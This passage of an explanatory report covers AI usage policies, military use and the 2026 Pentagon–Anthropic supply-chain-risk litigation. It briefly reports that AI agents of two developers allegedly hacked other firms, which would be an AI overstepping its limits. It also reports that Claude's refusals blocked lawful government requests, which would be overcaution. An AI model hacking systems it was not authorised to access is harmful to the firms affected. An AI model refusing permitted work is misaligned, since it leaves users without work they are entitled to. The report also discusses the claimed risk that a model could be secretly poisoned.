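A developer could now be fined for refusing to give its usage policy to a downstream provider, but this part of Article 53 does not require the developer to enforce that policy. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise from use. Failing to enforce a usage policy could therefore become a legal problem for them if they relied on the policy to reduce a risk.

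The Commission's first known inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic concern the conduct of their AI agents rather than their usage policies. In October 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. By 6 December, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A usage policy would not have helped because it binds a developer's customers, not the developer.

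The Commission also has no authority over AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the Act excludes them. EU law therefore does not determine what a developer may forbid an army to do.

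## Military use: from OpenAI's 2024 rewrite to the Anthropic court cases

OpenAI banned all military use of its models until January 2024. Two years later, the Pentagon was telling its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use. Anthropic kept two restrictions, and the US government declared the company a risk to national security.

### OpenAI drops its ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. A rewrite that week removed the words "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The new policy barred users from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. A navy that used ChatGPT to sort purchase orders would have broken the old rule but not the new one.

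OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first said the company wanted broad principles that were easy to remember. Felix later said it also wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason explains the change better, because the ban on "military and warfare" was already easy to understand but apparently ruled out working with DARPA.

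Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about AI risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised complying with the law, and that much military work is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought OpenAI could now supply the systems around a weapon, such as command and control, while claiming not to be involved with weapons. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, found the wording vague and wondered how OpenAI would enforce it. In 2023, OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the old ban against the Pentagon.

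### Exceptions for government customers

Few of the policies Klyman studied named weapons or surveillance, so most developers had few such restrictions to relax. Anthropic's policy restricted both, but the company made exceptions for governments. In June 2024 it announced that selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, though not to design weapons or carry out malicious cyber operations.

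By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon were much looser. They allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The terms still banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a model picks a target and launches a strike without a human decision.

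Meta's policy for Llama had prohibited military uses, but in November 2024 the company opened the models to US defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge had been one of the industry's best-known limits on military work, though it covered Google's own conduct rather than its customers'. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

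### The "any lawful use" clause

That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to write "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services.

An "any lawful use" clause matters wherever a developer's policy is stricter than the law. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of a million Americans and wants to use a model to work out who attended which protests. A developer's ban on mass surveillance could prohibit this even if no statute did. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the agency would only have to conclude that the analysis was legal.

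Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The company also believed that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

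Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

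The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March. That week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which accepted use for all lawful purposes. The contract text OpenAI published also limited autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but tied those limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". Press reports describe similar lawful-use terms for xAI and Google.

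### Why there were two designations

Hegseth invoked two rarely used laws at once, each of which lets the government shut a supplier out of its contracts. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, identified one earlier public case, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
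| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Systems covered | National security systems | Government information technology more broadly |
| Court | Federal trial courts | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
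| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

Anthropic therefore had to file two lawsuits, which it did on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the section 3252 designation and both social media orders. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war. In practice, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep using it, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

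### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin struck down the designation made under section 3252. That law covers covert attacks by an adversary, such as hidden malicious code, and Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

The Pentagon had also misunderstood how much control Anthropic has over Claude once it is installed. In the memo behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not dispute this. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it.

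Anthropic was thus in much the same position as an open-weight developer, and Lin called its two limits "a purely contractual limit". The Pentagon could have broken them without Anthropic noticing, but it objected to having agreed to them at all.

The government's lawyers resorted to arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that almost any software supplier could do this, and that only Anthropic's questions and public criticism set it apart. Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand.

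The government's other actions also made its fears hard to believe. A few days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to compel the company's services as essential. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." According to news reports that Lin cited, the Pentagon's National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model by April.

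Lin's ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, for which the government conceded it had no statutory basis. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, provided it did so lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The 2018 law's wording is broader, and on 25 September two of three judges held that it covered Anthropic. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) recounts that the majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" their dictionary meanings. To manipulate a product is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to deny a function is to decline to allow it. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this reading turns a law against foreign spying into a way to pressure suppliers.

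On this reading, motive is irrelevant. A drone maker that openly programs its drones not to fly near airports also "manipulates" a design to "deny" a function. To exclude the company, the government must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Judges tend to defer to the Pentagon on such findings, so these conditions may not protect suppliers much.

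The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies heavily on how Claude is trained. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A contractual ban differs from a model's refusal, but the majority treated both as reasons to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Anthropic could not change a model once it was installed, but it would shape the next one, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

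There was little evidence of actual failures. The refusals the government cited in Lin's court occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Katsas also cited a dispute over a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude, reportedly in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that Anthropic called this a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Still, a commander who had heard of the dispute could reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic would object to a later operation.

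The majority reached the opposite conclusion to Lin's on free speech. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, but the Pentagon still gave it a contract and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which Katsas concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

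The timing does not show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. Michael's memo partly supports both courts, because it lists both the restrictive terms and the hostile publicity as sources of risk. The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin had to explain a ban on doing any business with Anthropic, which makes little sense as a response to a contract dispute, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

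The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, considered the company's response and rejected it in June, so the judges thought an earlier hearing would have changed nothing.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a word such as "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which in this law include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In Henderson's view, "manipulate" should therefore cover only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being treated as a national security threat. Henderson did not need to decide the free speech question because she found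 that the statute did not authorise the designation.

The majority accepted Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible on the definition of a supply chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for preferring a dictionary to the record of Congress's concerns. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The petition was still pending in late November.

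### Who should decide?

The government's main argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no say over Anthropic's management. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but does not accept that it may embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

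There is also a practical argument that soldiers need to know before an operation whether a tool will work. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, that is a good reason to reject case-by-case permission. The argument is weaker against fixed limits, which commanders can plan around, as they do with an aircraft's range. But "mass surveillance" has no precise definition, so someone has to decide whether a particular search counts.

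Anthropic's best argument on autonomous weapons is that it trains and tests Claude, so it has good grounds for judging when the model is likely to fail. A manufacturer that sells a product for a purpose it considers unsafe also shares responsibility for the result. The Pentagon can run its own tests and knows far more about combat, but its right to decide when to fight does not make Claude more reliable.

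Anthropic's argument about surveillance depends on gaps in the law. Legislators wrote many privacy rules when the cost of paying people to read records limited how agencies could use them. If AI removes that cost, a practice can remain lawful on a scale that no legislature chose to allow. The counterargument is that Congress should close such gaps, rather than a company with unelected leaders doing so by contract.

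According to Fox News, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, accepting Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little in practice. But officials can change their minds, and a contract would have bound their successors for as long as it lasted. This is one reason for Anthropic to want the limits in writing and for the Pentagon to resist.

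The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon in refusing Anthropic's terms and buying from someone else, but it does not show that a supplier who refuses the Pentagon's terms is dangerous. The better case for going further is that other contractors already used Claude in their products, so ending one contract would not have removed it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could make a clean break rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had not raised the concern about Claude in other contractors' products.

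The penalty also affects companies outside the dispute. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, more than ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. A smaller supplier might not survive a loss on that scale, so it would have good reason to accept "any lawful use" without arguing.
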